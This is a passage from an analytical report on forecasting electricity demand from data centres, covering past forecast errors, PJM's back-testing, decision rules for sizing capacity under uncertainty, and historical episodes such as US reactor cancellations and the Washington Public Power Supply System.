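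In a May 1999 *Forbes* article headlined "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated that creating, storing and moving 2 megabytes of data took about a pound of coal (reprinted in Mills and Lovins, 1999, *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). A pound of coal generates roughly 1 kWh, so at that ratio an hour of high-definition video today would take about 1,500 kWh, as much as an average American home uses in seven weeks.

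Mills claimed in a report that the internet had used 8% of US electricity in 1998 and, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2001), that its share would grow to half within two decades. In *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'*, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) checked his assumptions one by one, replacing them with measurements where these existed and with more accurate estimates elsewhere. Some of his figures were more than ten times too high, and the corrected total was about an eighth of his, or roughly 1% of US electricity.

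In February 2000, Mills made a broader claim to Congress, that the whole digital economy used 13% of US electricity. Koomey replied that August that all office, telephone and network equipment used about 3%, including the electricity needed to make it, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's page *Energy End-Use Forecasting*. In the rebuttal, which the laboratory published, Koomey complained that Mills's analysis had by then "achieved the status of conventional wisdom". Data centres now use 4% to 5% of US electricity, well after the end of the two decades covered by Mills's forecast. That figure leaves out home computers and phone networks, but adding them could not bring it to the half he predicted.

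Electricity demand from data centres grew quickly in the early 2000s, then nearly stopped growing. Eric Masanet, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the world's data centres did about 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity. By that estimate, the electricity used per unit of computing fell by 84%, or about 20% a year.

Chips improved, and companies used them more efficiently. Many servers had sat almost idle while drawing much of their full power. Software that runs many jobs on one machine let companies do the same work with fewer servers. Companies also moved their computing from small server rooms to large cloud data centres with much more efficient cooling. If cooling and other losses in a server room take 1 kWh for every 1 kWh that reaches the servers, and a new data centre cuts those losses to 0.1 kWh, total use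 falls from 2 kWh to 1.1 kWh, or by 45%. That saving can't be repeated, because only 0.1 kWh of losses remains.

The 1999 forecast, which opponents of new construction often cite, is a weaker precedent than it looks. An opinion piece in Utility Dive argues that efficiency gains prevented the growth people had feared then, and that load projections since 2006 have often been far too high. But Mills was wrong by a factor of eight about electricity that the internet was already using, whereas utilities can meter the data centres on their own lines. The gains of the 2010s also came partly from reducing idle servers and improving poor cooling, and large new AI data centres have much less of both problems. The 1999 case does show that a forecaster can be right about the growth in computing and still be badly wrong about electricity.

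### PJM checks its data-centre forecasts

In May 2026 PJM published its first comparison of forecast and actual demand from large loads, the *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026). According to Boyd's *Data Center Accuracy Report* (2026), PJM had received frequent questions about how certain the forecasts were, and it plans to repeat the comparison every May. The main test compares the January 2025 forecast with the July 2025 peak, in megawatts.

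| Zone | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 5,563 | 4,970 | 12% |
| AEP | 1,726 | 1,761 | −2% |
| ComEd | 623 | 546 | 14% |
| PSE&G | 255 | 289 | −12% |
| Four other zones | 0 | 169 | |
| Total | 8,167 | 7,735 | 5.6% |

The total understates the error because the last four zones had 169 MW that PJM had not forecast, which offset part of the shortfall in Dominion. In the four zones with a forecast, the error was 7.9%. The actual figures, which come from the utilities, are also uncertain, and the forecasts may include large customers other than data centres. PSE&G has reported a summer peak of 394 MW for its data centres in 2025, more than 100 MW above the figure in PJM's report, possibly because the two cover different sites or hours.

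A 5.6% error in forecast demand can mean a much larger error in forecast growth. If demand had been 6,500 MW a year earlier, PJM would have forecast growth of 1,667 MW and seen 1,235 MW, so its growth forecast would have been 35% too high. Most of the demand in July 2025 came from buildings that were already running when PJM made the forecast, and meter readings show how much those buildings use. The test therefore barely measures how well PJM can predict how many of the planned projects developers will build, which it needs to know for 2035.

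The location of the demand will also change. Dominion, which has forecast data centre demand for more than a decade, had 64% of it in July 2025, but PJM expects that share to fall to about a third by 2035. AEP, ComEd and PSE&G, which also have forecasting records, would together account for about 43%. The remaining quarter would be in zones with little or no record. Utilities in the Pittsburgh, northern New Jersey and Washington areas first submitted large loads to PJM for the 2026 forecast. The test also assessed an older method, because PJM did not separate firm from non-firm projects until January 2026.

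Back-testing will become more useful as the forecasts age. In May 2027 PJM can check its January 2025 forecast for July 2026, and in May 2037 it can check its current forecast for 2036. The national association of state utility regulators has recommended that forecasters back-test routinely, according to RMI's *Planners have tools to manage large load forecast uncertainty*.

### When forecasts were too low

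NERC's forecasts kept falling after they had reached a realistic level. Demand revived in late 1983, but utilities attributed this to the weather and cut their forecasts again, according to the 1984 article *Current utility long-term forecasts of electric demand*. The article suggests that they had overlooked the effect of falling real prices. Demand in 1984 was stronger than they had expected. In 1989 utilities expected growth of 1.9% a year, but electricity use grew 2.4% a year in the 1990s, so the forecast was about 5% too low after ten years.

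Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, found that from 1987 utilities raised their forecasts by little more than the amount by which demand in the latest year had exceeded them. They raised the starting point but kept the growth rate at about 2%. Hudson thought many utilities had a reason to forecast low, since a low forecast meant less pressure from regulators to commit to large plants that might prove unnecessary.

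*NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, March 2004) claimed that NERC had underestimated growth in the US summer peak in every period since 1983 for which figures existed. A reply in the magazine's *Letters to the Editor* called the comparison invalid because forecasts assume average temperatures, while recorded peaks reflect the actual weather. Forecasts also leave out factories that have agreed to switch off when power is short, but these factories stay on and count towards the actual peak when there is enough power.

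Unusual weather doesn't explain much of the underestimates, because over twenty years it should make some forecasts too low and others too high. Factories are a better explanation, since they could make many forecasts err in the same direction. But neither affects yearly energy use much, and energy use also grew faster than utilities had forecast in 1989. The underestimates were probably real, though small compared with the overestimates of the 1970s.

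The latest underestimate could be much larger. Grid Strategies reported that by 2025, utilities' five-year forecast of growth in peak demand was nearly seven times the one they had made in 2022. The 2022 forecast of about 3% growth over five years was almost certainly too low, since the EIA expects electricity use to grow by 2.2% in 2026 alone. The size of the error is still unknown because the newer figure is also a forecast. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) found that utilities' forecasts had jumped in 2023, although national data for recent years showed no rapid growth in demand.

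### Do the errors lean one way?

Some analysts think forecasts are biased upwards by design. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a study for an environmental law group, argues that utilities that own power stations have little reason to doubt developers' requests, because new plants add to their profits. The point is fair, but Hudson described utilities under similar regulation that preferred low forecasts because they feared paying for idle plants. The incentive changes with regulators' recent decisions.

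Forecasters have tended to be slow to accept that growth had changed, so their forecasts were too high when it had slowed and too low when it had picked up. In the mid-1970s many utilities treated slow growth as an anomaly, and in 1983 they attributed fast growth to the weather. After 2008 the western utilities waited for a recovery that didn't come, and in 2022 most of the country's utilities expected demand to stay flat.

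The 2025 forecasts differ from earlier ones in predicting a change in growth before most of it has shown up in metered use. Utilities expect electricity use to grow 5.7% a year, after growth of 0.9% a year from 2021 to 2024. They are relying on applications from customers, and the closest parallel in the older evidence is the western utilities with many industrial customers, which heard about openings but seldom about closures. If electricity use grows half as fast as utilities forecast, their total for 2030 will be about 15% too high.

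## Deciding how much to build when demand is uncertain

A planner who suspects that a forecast is 15% too high still has to decide how much capacity to order. That requires estimating how likely each level of demand is and what ordering too much or too little would cost.

Suppose a utility must choose now how much to build for data centres that may open in five years. The extra demand will be 0, 1,000 or 2,000 MW, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. New capacity costs $150,000 per MW a year. Each MW of shortfall costs customers $300,000 a year.

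### The value of lost load

The $300,000 is 30 hours of shortage a year multiplied by $10,000 per MWh. A utility with too little capacity runs short only when demand is near its peak or several plants have broken down. The $10,000 is the value of lost load, the estimated cost to customers of each MWh they want but cannot get. It is more than 50 times what an American household pays for a MWh.

The losses from a shortage are hard to measure. EPRI Journal's *Planning for Uncertainty* (1978) lists spoiled goods, lost business and the emergency generators that customers buy for themselves. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) reports that Britain's grid operator valued them at £17,000 per MWh of unmet demand in 2015. The figure should be much lower for a data centre that can run on its own generators during a shortage, because it loses little more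 than the cost of the fuel.

### The amount with the lowest expected cost

The table shows the yearly cost of each choice, in millions of dollars. For example, if the utility builds 1,000 MW and demand is 2,000 MW, it pays $150 million for capacity and its customers lose $300 million.

| Capacity built | Demand 0 MW (30%) | Demand 1,000 MW (40%) | Demand 2,000 MW (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
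| 0 MW | 0 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| 1,000 MW | 150 | 150 | 450 | 240 |
| 2,000 MW | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Building 1,000 MW is best. If shortages cost twice as much, the expected costs become $600 million, $330 million and $300 million, so building 2,000 MW is best, even though the forecast is the same.

One can reach the same answers a megawatt at a time. Another megawatt is worth building if the chance that customers will need it, multiplied by the cost of a shortage, exceeds what it costs. The utility should therefore keep building until the chance that its capacity covers demand reaches:

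(shortage cost − capacity cost) ÷ shortage cost

In the first case, the target is (300 − 150) ÷ 300 = 50%. The chance of having enough capacity is 30% with nothing built and 70% with 1,000 MW, so 1,000 MW is enough. Doubling the shortage cost raises the target to (600 − 150) ÷ 600 = 75%, so 1,000 MW falls just short. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must decide in the morning how many copies to buy for the day.

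Two planners who agree about demand can thus disagree about how much to build because they value reliability differently. With 30 hours of shortage, building nothing is best if lost load is valued below about $7,100 per MWh, and building 2,000 MW is best if lost load is valued above about $16,700. A planner who used the British figure would build 2,000 MW.

Planners often express the same trade-off in hours. If shortages cost $10,000 per MWh, a megawatt of capacity that costs $150,000 a year pays for itself if it prevents at least 15 hours of shortage a year. The British report put the cost of new capacity at £49,000 per MW. Dividing that by £17,000 per MWh gives 2.9 hours, close to the country's official standard of three hours a year.

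North American planners commonly aim for shortages on no more than one day in ten years, a standard that Xie and colleagues date to the 1960s. If such a day includes five hours of shortage, the average is half an hour a year. If capacity costs $150,000 per MW a year, the standard is justified only if lost load is worth $300,000 per MWh, thirty times the figure in the example. Revenue from selling electricity lowers a new plant's net cost, but probably not by enough to close that gap, so customers in these systems pay for more capacity than the comparison of costs would justify.

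The example assumes 30 hours of shortage for every missing megawatt, but a system that is 2,000 MW short runs out of power more often than one that is 1,000 MW short. In the British data, Anderson and Zachary found that expected unserved energy (the electricity that customers want but do not get) falls roughly exponentially as capacity rises. Large shortfalls therefore cost more per megawatt than small ones, which favours building somewhat more.

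### Choosing without probabilities

The probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% are the weakest part of the calculation. A utility can estimate how likely a project is to go ahead from how far it has progressed, but it has little evidence about how many data centres will need power in 2035. Some planners therefore use rules that don't use probabilities.

One rule is to choose the plan with the lowest worst-case cost. In the example, the worst cases are $600 million, $450 million and $300 million, so the utility builds 2,000 MW. The rule depends only on each plan's worst outcome, so it would give the same answer if the chance of 2,000 MW of demand were one in a thousand.

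Another rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much more a decision costs than the best decision would have cost, given the demand that actually appeared. If demand turns out to be 2,000 MW, the best choice was to build 2,000 MW for $300 million. A utility that built 1,000 MW pays $450 million, so its regret is $150 million.

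| Capacity built | Regret at 0 MW | Regret at 1,000 MW | Regret at 2,000 MW | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 0 | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| 1,000 MW | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 2,000 MW | 300 | 150 | 0 | 300 |

This rule leads to 1,000 MW. Anderson and Zachary explain why planners prefer it to worst-case cost. Regret excludes the costs that no decision could have avoided, whereas if one scenario is very expensive whatever the planner does, the worst-case rule favours the plan that is slightly better there, even if it is much worse in every other scenario.

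The regret rule still requires judgement, even though it uses no probabilities. If the utility can build any amount up to 2,000 MW, the rule always multiplies the highest demand by the same ratio as before, giving 2,000 × 50% = 1,000 MW, or 2,000 × 75% = 1,500 MW with the doubled shortage cost. A planner who thought every level of demand between 0 and 2,000 MW equally likely would build the same amounts, so using the rule is equivalent to assuming those probabilities.

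The rule is also very sensitive to the highest scenario. Suppose an analyst adds a case with 4,000 MW of demand and gives it a 1% chance, taken from the 2,000 MW case. Building 1,000 MW still has the lowest expected cost, but the regret rule now gives 2,000 MW and the worst-case rule gives 4,000 MW.

In 2015 Britain's grid operator used regret to recommend how much capacity the country should secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios, but Anderson and Zachary showed that the two most extreme ones alone determined the recommendation of 47.8 GW. The other 17 could have changed a good deal without affecting it. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts was still worried about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

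A stranger flaw is that a plan nobody would choose can change the decision. If the shortage cost in the example rises slightly, to $320,000 per MW, the worst regret is $170 million for 1,000 MW and $300 million for 2,000 MW, so the utility builds 1,000 MW. If the regulator then rules out building nothing, which the utility would not have chosen anyway, the cheapest remaining choice when demand is zero is 1,000 MW. The worst regret of building 2,000 MW falls to $150 million, and the utility switches to 2,000 MW. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) points out that neither worst-case cost nor probability-weighted analysis has this problem. Anderson and Zachary warn that companies competing to build network projects could exploit it, because a losing proposal can still affect which of the others goes ahead.

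*The Scenario Culture* (2019) argues that the regret rule builds the decision maker's own discomfort into the method, and that it would be better to justify the decision with evidence. Public bodies have a reason to like the rule, though, because their choices are worth a lot of money to particular companies and a fixed procedure protects public bodies from accusations of favouritism. Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise: planners set limits on the scenarios' probabilities, for example by stating that an extreme scenario is less likely than the central one it was derived from.

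### Paying to wait

Suppose the utility can secure permits, sites and equipment slots for 2,000 MW at $20,000 per MW a year, and can still finish the plants in time if it waits until demand is clear. Holding all 2,000 MW costs $40 million. The utility then builds exactly what customers need, which is 1,000 MW on average and costs an average of $150 million. The expected total is $190 million, compared with $240 million for the best plan that commits before demand is known.

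Economists call this arrangement a real option, after the financial contract that gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a set price. A perfect forecast would be worth $90 million a year to this utility, the difference between $240 million and $150 million. The option captures $50 million of that and would be worth buying at any price up to $45,000 per MW. If demand were certain to be 1,000 MW, the utility would learn nothing by waiting and the holding fee would be wasted.

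Planners in the Pacific Northwest adopted this approach in the early 1980s. *The Path Along the Ridge*, a discussion paper for the region's power planning council, proposed managing uncertain demand across the whole region instead of one utility at a time, and acknowledged that this was a substantial departure from normal practice. In November 1982 the council adopted a policy of acquiring options. Ten years later the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the region's dams, was setting up a portfolio of options. Bonneville's *Payment of preconstruction and investigation expenses to sponsors* (1992) lists the preconstruction expenses the agency could pay, including licences, environmental studies, land options, surveys and engineering fees, but not equipment.

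That exclusion would be a serious weakness today, because equipment takes longer to obtain than anything else a gas plant needs. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts the lead time for a new turbine at five to seven years, longer than manufacturers' figures. A utility with a permitted site but no turbine could still be waiting for one several years after the customer's data centre opened.

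Late delivery quickly cancels the benefit. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the plants will not be ready in the year in question, and that the utility then pays nothing for capacity but its customers bear the whole shortage. The expected cost is:

$40 million + ⅔ × $150 million + ⅓ × $300 million = $240 million

This is no better than building 1,000 MW at once. Waiting suits solar farms and batteries, which crews can build quickly once the permits are in place. It suits a gas plant only if the utility has also reserved the turbine. A utility that didn't end up needing its turbine could probably sell the reservation while the backlog lasts, which would make reserving one cheaper. In an AI downturn, however, many utilities would be trying to sell at the same time.

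### The over/under models of the 1970s

American utilities began to treat uncertainty this way when their forecasts became unreliable. Rene Males, who had once run forecasting at Commonwealth Edison in Chicago, told EPRI Journal that his chairman had thought drawing a line with a ruler was enough, because growth was so regular that a ten-year forecast would be off by a year at most. By 1978 nuclear plants took 12 years or more to plan and build, and nobody knew how customers would respond to higher prices.

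In 1976 a study for California's energy commission found that the best rate of expansion was significantly higher when demand was uncertain than when it was known. EPRI then worked with the consultancy Decision Focus and four utilities to develop an over/under capacity model. The planner drew a tree of possible futures, in which demand growth in each period could be high, medium or low, each with a probability, and chose a reserve margin, such as 20%. The computer followed every path through the tree, ordering plants to keep to that margin and delaying them if demand grew more slowly than expected. It added up the cost of plants, fuel and outages for each path, then averaged the paths by their probability. Repeating this for other margins gave a curve of expected cost against reserve margin.

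Costs rose when the reserve margin was too low or too high, but they rose faster when it was too low. When reserves were low and demand grew quickly, utilities had to burn expensive fuel in plants they could build fast, or cut customers off. When reserves were high, newer plants saved some fuel, which offset part of their cost. The lowest-cost margin was 24% for one hypothetical utility, which had many oil-fired plants to replace, and nearly 40% for another, which relied on a few large units and would be badly short if one broke down.

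The model's arithmetic was sound, but its answer depended on the tree of demand forecasts it was given. Utilities in 1977 expected demand to grow by 5.7% a year, more than twice the rate that followed. If planners centre the tree on such a forecast, the model will treat a real slowdown as unlikely and recommend building to prevent shortages that never come. By 1982 the national reserve margin had reached 57%, well above the best margin for either example utility. EPRI was also funded by the utilities, and its conclusion supported their construction plans. The model's method of adjusting orders as demand became clearer has lasted better.

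Xie and colleagues describe the modern versions. In a two-stage model, the planner commits to all the plants first and can later change only how they run. In a multi-stage model, the planner can also change what to build as news arrives, for example when a data centre signs its contract or starts construction. The multi-stage model describes large customers better but is much harder to compute. A ten-year scenario tree with three branches a year has 59,049 end points, and the model needs investment decisions at every branching.

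### Smaller and faster plants

The usual comparison of plants by cost per MWh leaves out the value of a short lead time. *Effect of demand uncertainty on the relative economics of electrical-generation technologies* points out that the quality of the demand forecast a utility relies on varies with the plant's lead time. A utility needs a ten-year forecast to order a plant with a ten-year lead time, but only a two-year forecast if the lead time is two years.

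The example shows how much extra a fast plant is worth. Suppose the utility can buy either the usual slow plant at $150,000 per MW or a fast plant that it can order after demand is known, with no holding fee. There is a 70% chance that customers will need the first 1,000 MW, so fast plant is cheaper for that capacity if it costs less than 150,000 ÷ 0.7 = $214,000 per MW. There is only a 30% chance that they will need the next 1,000 MW, so building that capacity in advance is not worthwhile. Fast plant is worth buying for it at any price below the $300,000 per MW cost of a shortage. If fast plant costs $240,000 per MW, the best plan is to build 1,000 MW of slow plant now and add fast plant if demand reaches 2,000 MW. The expected cost is 150 + 0.3 × 240 = $222 million, which is $18 million less than using slow plant alone.

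This agrees with older research. *Electricity supply planning when demand is uncertain*, a report for the staff of a state commission, found that the cheapest plan often included a substantial share of short-lead-time plants even though their electricity cost more. *Planning Electric Power Systems Under Demand Uncertainty with Different Technology Lead Times* (1999) develops criteria for choosing such a mix.

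Small units also let a utility stop building after any one of them. Batteries are the obvious fast option today, though they help less with data centres that run all night than with a short summer peak.

### Seven data centres on one grid

Dong and colleagues applied these methods to transmission lines in November 2026. They used a simplified 21-point model of the Mid-Atlantic grid from *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (Shao, Yu and Wong, 2025). Seven of the points each have a proposed 3,000 MW data centre. The planner must decide how much capacity to add to existing lines before knowing which of the seven will open, which leaves 128 possible combinations. Unmet demand costs $10,000 per MWh.

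They compared several planning methods. The planner can build for all seven sites, or only for those whose probability is above a threshold. In stochastic planning, the planner weights all the combinations by probability and chooses the lines that minimise investment plus the expected cost of unserved energy. This is the expected-cost method from the example, applied to a network. Planning for the worst case produced the same lines on this grid as building for all seven sites.

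In the opening illustration, five sites each have an 80% chance of opening, and two others, here called A and B, each have a 10% chance. The last four columns show unserved energy in MWh a year.

| Plan | Investment a year | Five likely sites open | Five and A | Five and B | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build for all seven | $43.6 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build for the likely five | $3.3 million | 0 | 8,991 | 121,198 | 132,570 |
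| Probability-weighted | $18.5 million | 0 | 2,685 | 5,555 | 12,956 |

Building only for the five likely sites costs less up front but can cause a shortage if site B opens. The chance that B opens along with all five likely sites, but without A, is 0.8^5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.9%. The shortage would then cost $1.2 billion a year, so this case adds about $36 million to the expected yearly cost. Under the probability-weighted plan, it adds less than $2 million. Most planners would leave this case out, but the reduction in expected cost is more than twice the $15 million for that plan's extra lines.

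Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison for 397 sets of probabilities, with each site assigned 10%, 30%, 50% or 80%. To test what happens when planners get the probabilities wrong, they designed the lines with one set and calculated the results with another, for all 157,212 pairs. The table gives averages.

| Plan | Investment a year | Unserved energy, probabilities right | Total cost, probabilities right | Total cost, probabilities wrong |
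|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build for all seven | $43.6 million | 0 MWh | $43.6 million | $43.6 million |
| Sites at 30% or more | $28.3 million | 4,442 MWh | $72.7 million | $217.5 million |
| Sites at 50% or more | $16.5 million | 20,317 MWh | $219.7 million | $446.6 million |
| Sites at 80% | $7.6 million | 49,158 MWh | $499.1 million | $701.4 million |
| Probability-weighted | $26.4 million | 474 MWh | $31.1 million | $37.2 million |

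With the right probabilities, the weighted plan must rank first, because it minimises the same total that the comparison measures. The last column tests the plan more strictly, using inaccurate probabilities. Even when at least one site's probability was off by more than 50 percentage points, the weighted plan averaged $38.5 million, less than building for all seven sites. Building for all seven cost the same or less in about 18% of the pairs.

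A threshold plan that includes every data centre site with a probability of 30% or more costs more in lines than the weighted plan, yet leaves nine times as much energy unserved. Where the capacity goes matters more here than how much is spent, because the threshold plan provides ample capacity for the sites it includes and none for the others, while the weighted plan provides some for the less likely sites too.

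Dong and colleagues also calculated how much more each planner would have to spend to end all shortages once the outcome was known. For the 80% threshold, this averages $7.9 million a year, bringing total investment to $15.5 million, compared with $27.8 million for the weighted plan. Building for the likely sites and correcting mistakes later would therefore be the cheapest approach if the corrections were immediate. But a transmission line takes about ten years to build, and until it was ready, shortages under that plan would cost more than $490 million a year.

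A second test used a standard 24-point grid with seven 200 MW sites. The ranking was the same, but the margin was smaller. When the probabilities were wrong, the weighted plan cost $70.1 million and planning for the worst case cost $77.9 million. Building for all seven sites did not prevent every shortage, because an additional data centre can sometimes relieve a line by drawing power in the opposite direction.

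### Limits of the study

Neither grid is a real network. Dong and colleagues leave out the cost of generating power and do not require the system to survive the loss of a line, a requirement actual planners must meet. They take the probabilities as given and treat errors at different sites as unrelated, though planners are more likely to be too optimistic, or too cautious, about every site at once. Le Xie, one of the three researchers, sits on PJM's board of managers, though the paper states that its views are not PJM's.

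The most important simplification is treating the projects as independent. If five sites each have an 80% chance of opening, the chance that none opens, assuming independence, is 0.2^5, or one in 3,125. But a collapse in AI investment could cancel all five, and few people would put the chance of that so low. The table shows how a shared risk changes the decision for two data centres of 1,000 MW, each with a 50% chance of opening. It gives expected yearly cost, using the costs per megawatt from the earlier example.

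| Choice | Independent projects | Both open or neither does |
|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | $300 million | $300 million |
| Build 1,000 MW | $225 million | $300 million |
| Build 2,000 MW | $300 million | $300 million |
| Hold options on 2,000 MW | $190 million | $190 million |

When the projects are independent, building for one of them is a good compromise, since there is an even chance that exactly one opens. When either both open or neither does, 1,000 MW is always too much or too little, and on average it costs as much as building for both or for neither. The option to wait is then worth $110 million a year instead of $35 million. If AI data centres rise and fall together, Dong and colleagues' results probably overstate how well a planner can do by building an intermediate amount, and understate the value of being able to wait.

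The result also depends on the price of lost load. At higher prices, the weighted plan approached building for all seven sites. At low prices, it would build less. The shortages are brief, since the 132,570 MWh in the worst case above equals little more than six hours of full demand from the seven sites. On the averages in the second table, the 80% threshold would be cheaper than the weighted plan if each MWh of lost load cost less than about $390, which is not far above the fuel cost of a diesel generator. Data centres that agreed to run their backup generators for a few hours a year could therefore replace a good deal of new transmission.

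In a related result for a synthetic Texas grid, Xie and colleagues report that choosing sites in advance and letting data centres connect on condition that they could pause or shift their demand cut the wait for a first connection from 5–8 years to 12–18 months.

### Where no planner sets the total

In PJM, private companies decide what to build, and the capacity auction helps balance the cost of more capacity against the cost of shortages. Xie and colleagues explain that most such auctions no longer buy a fixed quantity. Instead, the grid operator sets a sloping demand curve, paying more per megawatt when capacity is scarce and less when it is plentiful. The curve roughly reflects the tradeoff between the two costs, but it is based on the load forecast. If the forecast is too high, the whole curve shifts toward more capacity, and prices jump when supply is tight. Holding the auction closer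 to the delivery year improves the forecast but leaves less time to build.

Investors also weigh different costs than a planner does. A company earns the market price, and each plant it adds lowers that price. Suppose it owns 5,000 MW and considers adding 1,000 MW at a cost of $30 per MWh produced, which would cut the price from $50 to $45 per MWh. The new plant would earn $45,000 an hour and cost $30,000, but the company's existing plants would earn $25,000 less, so it would not build. Crosier and colleagues show in a model of the Texas market that investment can stop for this reason while demand is still growing. With no new supply, prices in their model double from $30 to $60 per MWh over ten years. The argument is weaker for newcomers, which have no existing plants to lose earnings. Still, PJM's auction in July 2026 attracted only about 525 MW of new resources.

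### What utilities are doing

A utility that does plan the total can compare portfolios. *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* (Jesse Cohen, Drew Beyer and Lauren Shwisberg, August 2026), from the clean-energy research group RMI, models a mid-sized Midwestern utility planning for a large number of data centres, with scenarios in which all or only some of them arrive. If the utility plans for high demand, its fixed costs are $3.0 billion to $3.2 billion a year whatever happens, compared with $2.2 billion if it correctly plans for low demand. Planning for high demand when demand turns out low therefore costs it an extra $700 million a year, after allowing for lower fuel costs. If all customers shared that cost, the generation part of their rates would rise by 19%.

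A utility that builds only gas plants for the data centres pays more than one that uses a mix of gas, solar, batteries and flexible demand. The extra cost is $300 million a year if the data centres arrive and $400 million if they don't. RMI found that the cheapest mix in every scenario included at least 696 MW of gas, 4,341 MW of solar and 1,085 MW of flexible demand by 2030, along with some storage. It calls these "least-regrets" investments because they belong in the plan under all the scenarios, which is a different idea from the regret rule.

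RMI's study does not estimate the cost of building too little, so it cannot show how much the utility should build. If high and low demand are equally likely, planning for high demand is right whenever a shortage would cost more than $700 million a year. RMI says it omitted the cost of building too little because its type of model represents shortages poorly and overbuilding has been the more common error.

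In practice, utilities are mostly ordering gas. In December 2022, the utility plans that RMI tracks added up to 275 GW of gas capacity in 2035. By March 2026, that total had risen to 350 GW. Entergy intends to build more than 5,200 MW of gas plants in Louisiana to supply Meta. Georgia's regulators approved almost 10,000 MW of new capacity, nearly 6,000 MW of it gas, for a utility that expects 15,600 MW of demand from 32 large customers. Contracts can shift more of the risk to those customers, but they do not make the plants easier to cancel.

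RMI recommends buying in stages. Regulators would approve enough for the demand that is already firm, then approve more as customers sign contracts, post deposits or start construction. In Colorado's version, the utility follows a first round of bids with a supplementary round and keeps a pool of projects in case it needs more. Missouri's utilities update their plans every year.

Most utilities already test their plans against high and low demand, but the results do not necessarily affect what they buy. Carvallo and colleagues studied twelve western utilities and found no apparent relation between these tests and later purchases, even where the forecast had been badly wrong. They concluded that utilities should prioritize managing uncertainty over using more complex forecasting methods.

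## Past episodes of overbuilding and underbuilding

Planners have bought the wrong amount of capacity on a national scale several times. American utilities ordered far too many nuclear reactors before 1974, and private American companies built too many gas plants around 2000. South Africa went from a large surplus of power stations to nationwide power cuts. Britain went from shortages in the early 1960s to a surplus in the 1970s. These four episodes can be used to test the common industry claim that surpluses and shortages each lead to the other.

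### Why American utilities cancelled their reactors

American utilities ordered about 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, when most expected electricity use to keep growing at about 7% a year. Growth slowed sharply after the Arab oil embargo of October 1973. By the end of September 1974 utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100, totalling 110 GW, or 45% of the nuclear capacity they had ordered. Later cancellations took the total above 120. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) estimates that utilities had spent about $10 billion on the first 100.

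The agency also collected the reasons utilities gave. Many gave more than one.

| Reason | Reactors, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Lower demand forecast | about 50 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 (5 for this reason alone) |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 (none for this reason alone) |
| Another kind of plant had become cheaper | 18 |
| The state refused permission | 6 |

The Energy Information Administration checked the reasons utilities gave for cancelling reactors against industry data, because a company may prefer to blame the economy or its regulator. It concluded that a lower demand forecast was not always enough to justify a cancellation. A utility could postpone a reactor instead, and many reactors would have saved money by replacing oil and gas plants even if demand had stopped growing.

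Utilities cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units over the same period, totalling 23 GW. Slow demand growth reduced the need for every kind of plant, so much of the difference probably comes from problems that were worse for reactors, such as rising costs and long construction times.

Interest made long construction times very expensive. If a utility borrows $1 billion in equal yearly amounts to build a plant over six years at 6% interest, it owes $1.16 billion when the plant opens. If construction takes ten years and the rate is 12%, it owes $1.75 billion, even if the price of labour and materials has not changed. American utilities in the 1970s faced longer schedules, higher interest rates and rising construction costs at the same time.

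Safety regulation cannot have started the cancellations. Utilities had cancelled 28 reactors by the end of 1976, more than two years before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident made matters worse, because federal regulators then issued no operating licences for ten months.

Slow demand and shortage of money are harder to separate. Most utilities' shares were trading below book value, the accounting value of the company's assets per share, so every new share sold to pay for construction reduced the value of existing ones. These utilities had a strong reason to stop building, and a lower forecast let them do so without breaching their legal duty to serve customers. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, listed slower demand growth and difficult financing among five main causes of cancellations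 and delays. The others were slow regulation, doubts about the future of nuclear power, and construction problems such as a shortage of skilled workers.

### Five reactors in Washington State

The Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency that built power stations for publicly owned utilities in the Pacific Northwest, started five reactors and finished one. It relied on a regional forecast that a committee of utilities compiled each year. According to Financial History (2022), the committee simply collected and reported its members' figures.

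After the project failed, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, investigated it. They found that the committee had checked the utilities' arithmetic but not their forecasts (SEC 1988). Some utilities ignored the effect of price on demand. When an industrial company was considering sites in several districts, each utility could include the same factory in its forecast, as utilities today can do with data centres. In 1974 the committee forecast that the region would use 19,199 MW on average in 1981–82, but actual use was 15,105 MW. The committee lowered its forecast for that year seven times, and the last one was still too high.

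The agency paid for its first three reactors with about $6.2 billion of bonds, which the federal Bonneville Power Administration agreed to repay. It could not get the same backing for reactors 4 and 5. Instead, 88 local utilities promised to pay for their share of the two reactors whether or not the agency finished them.

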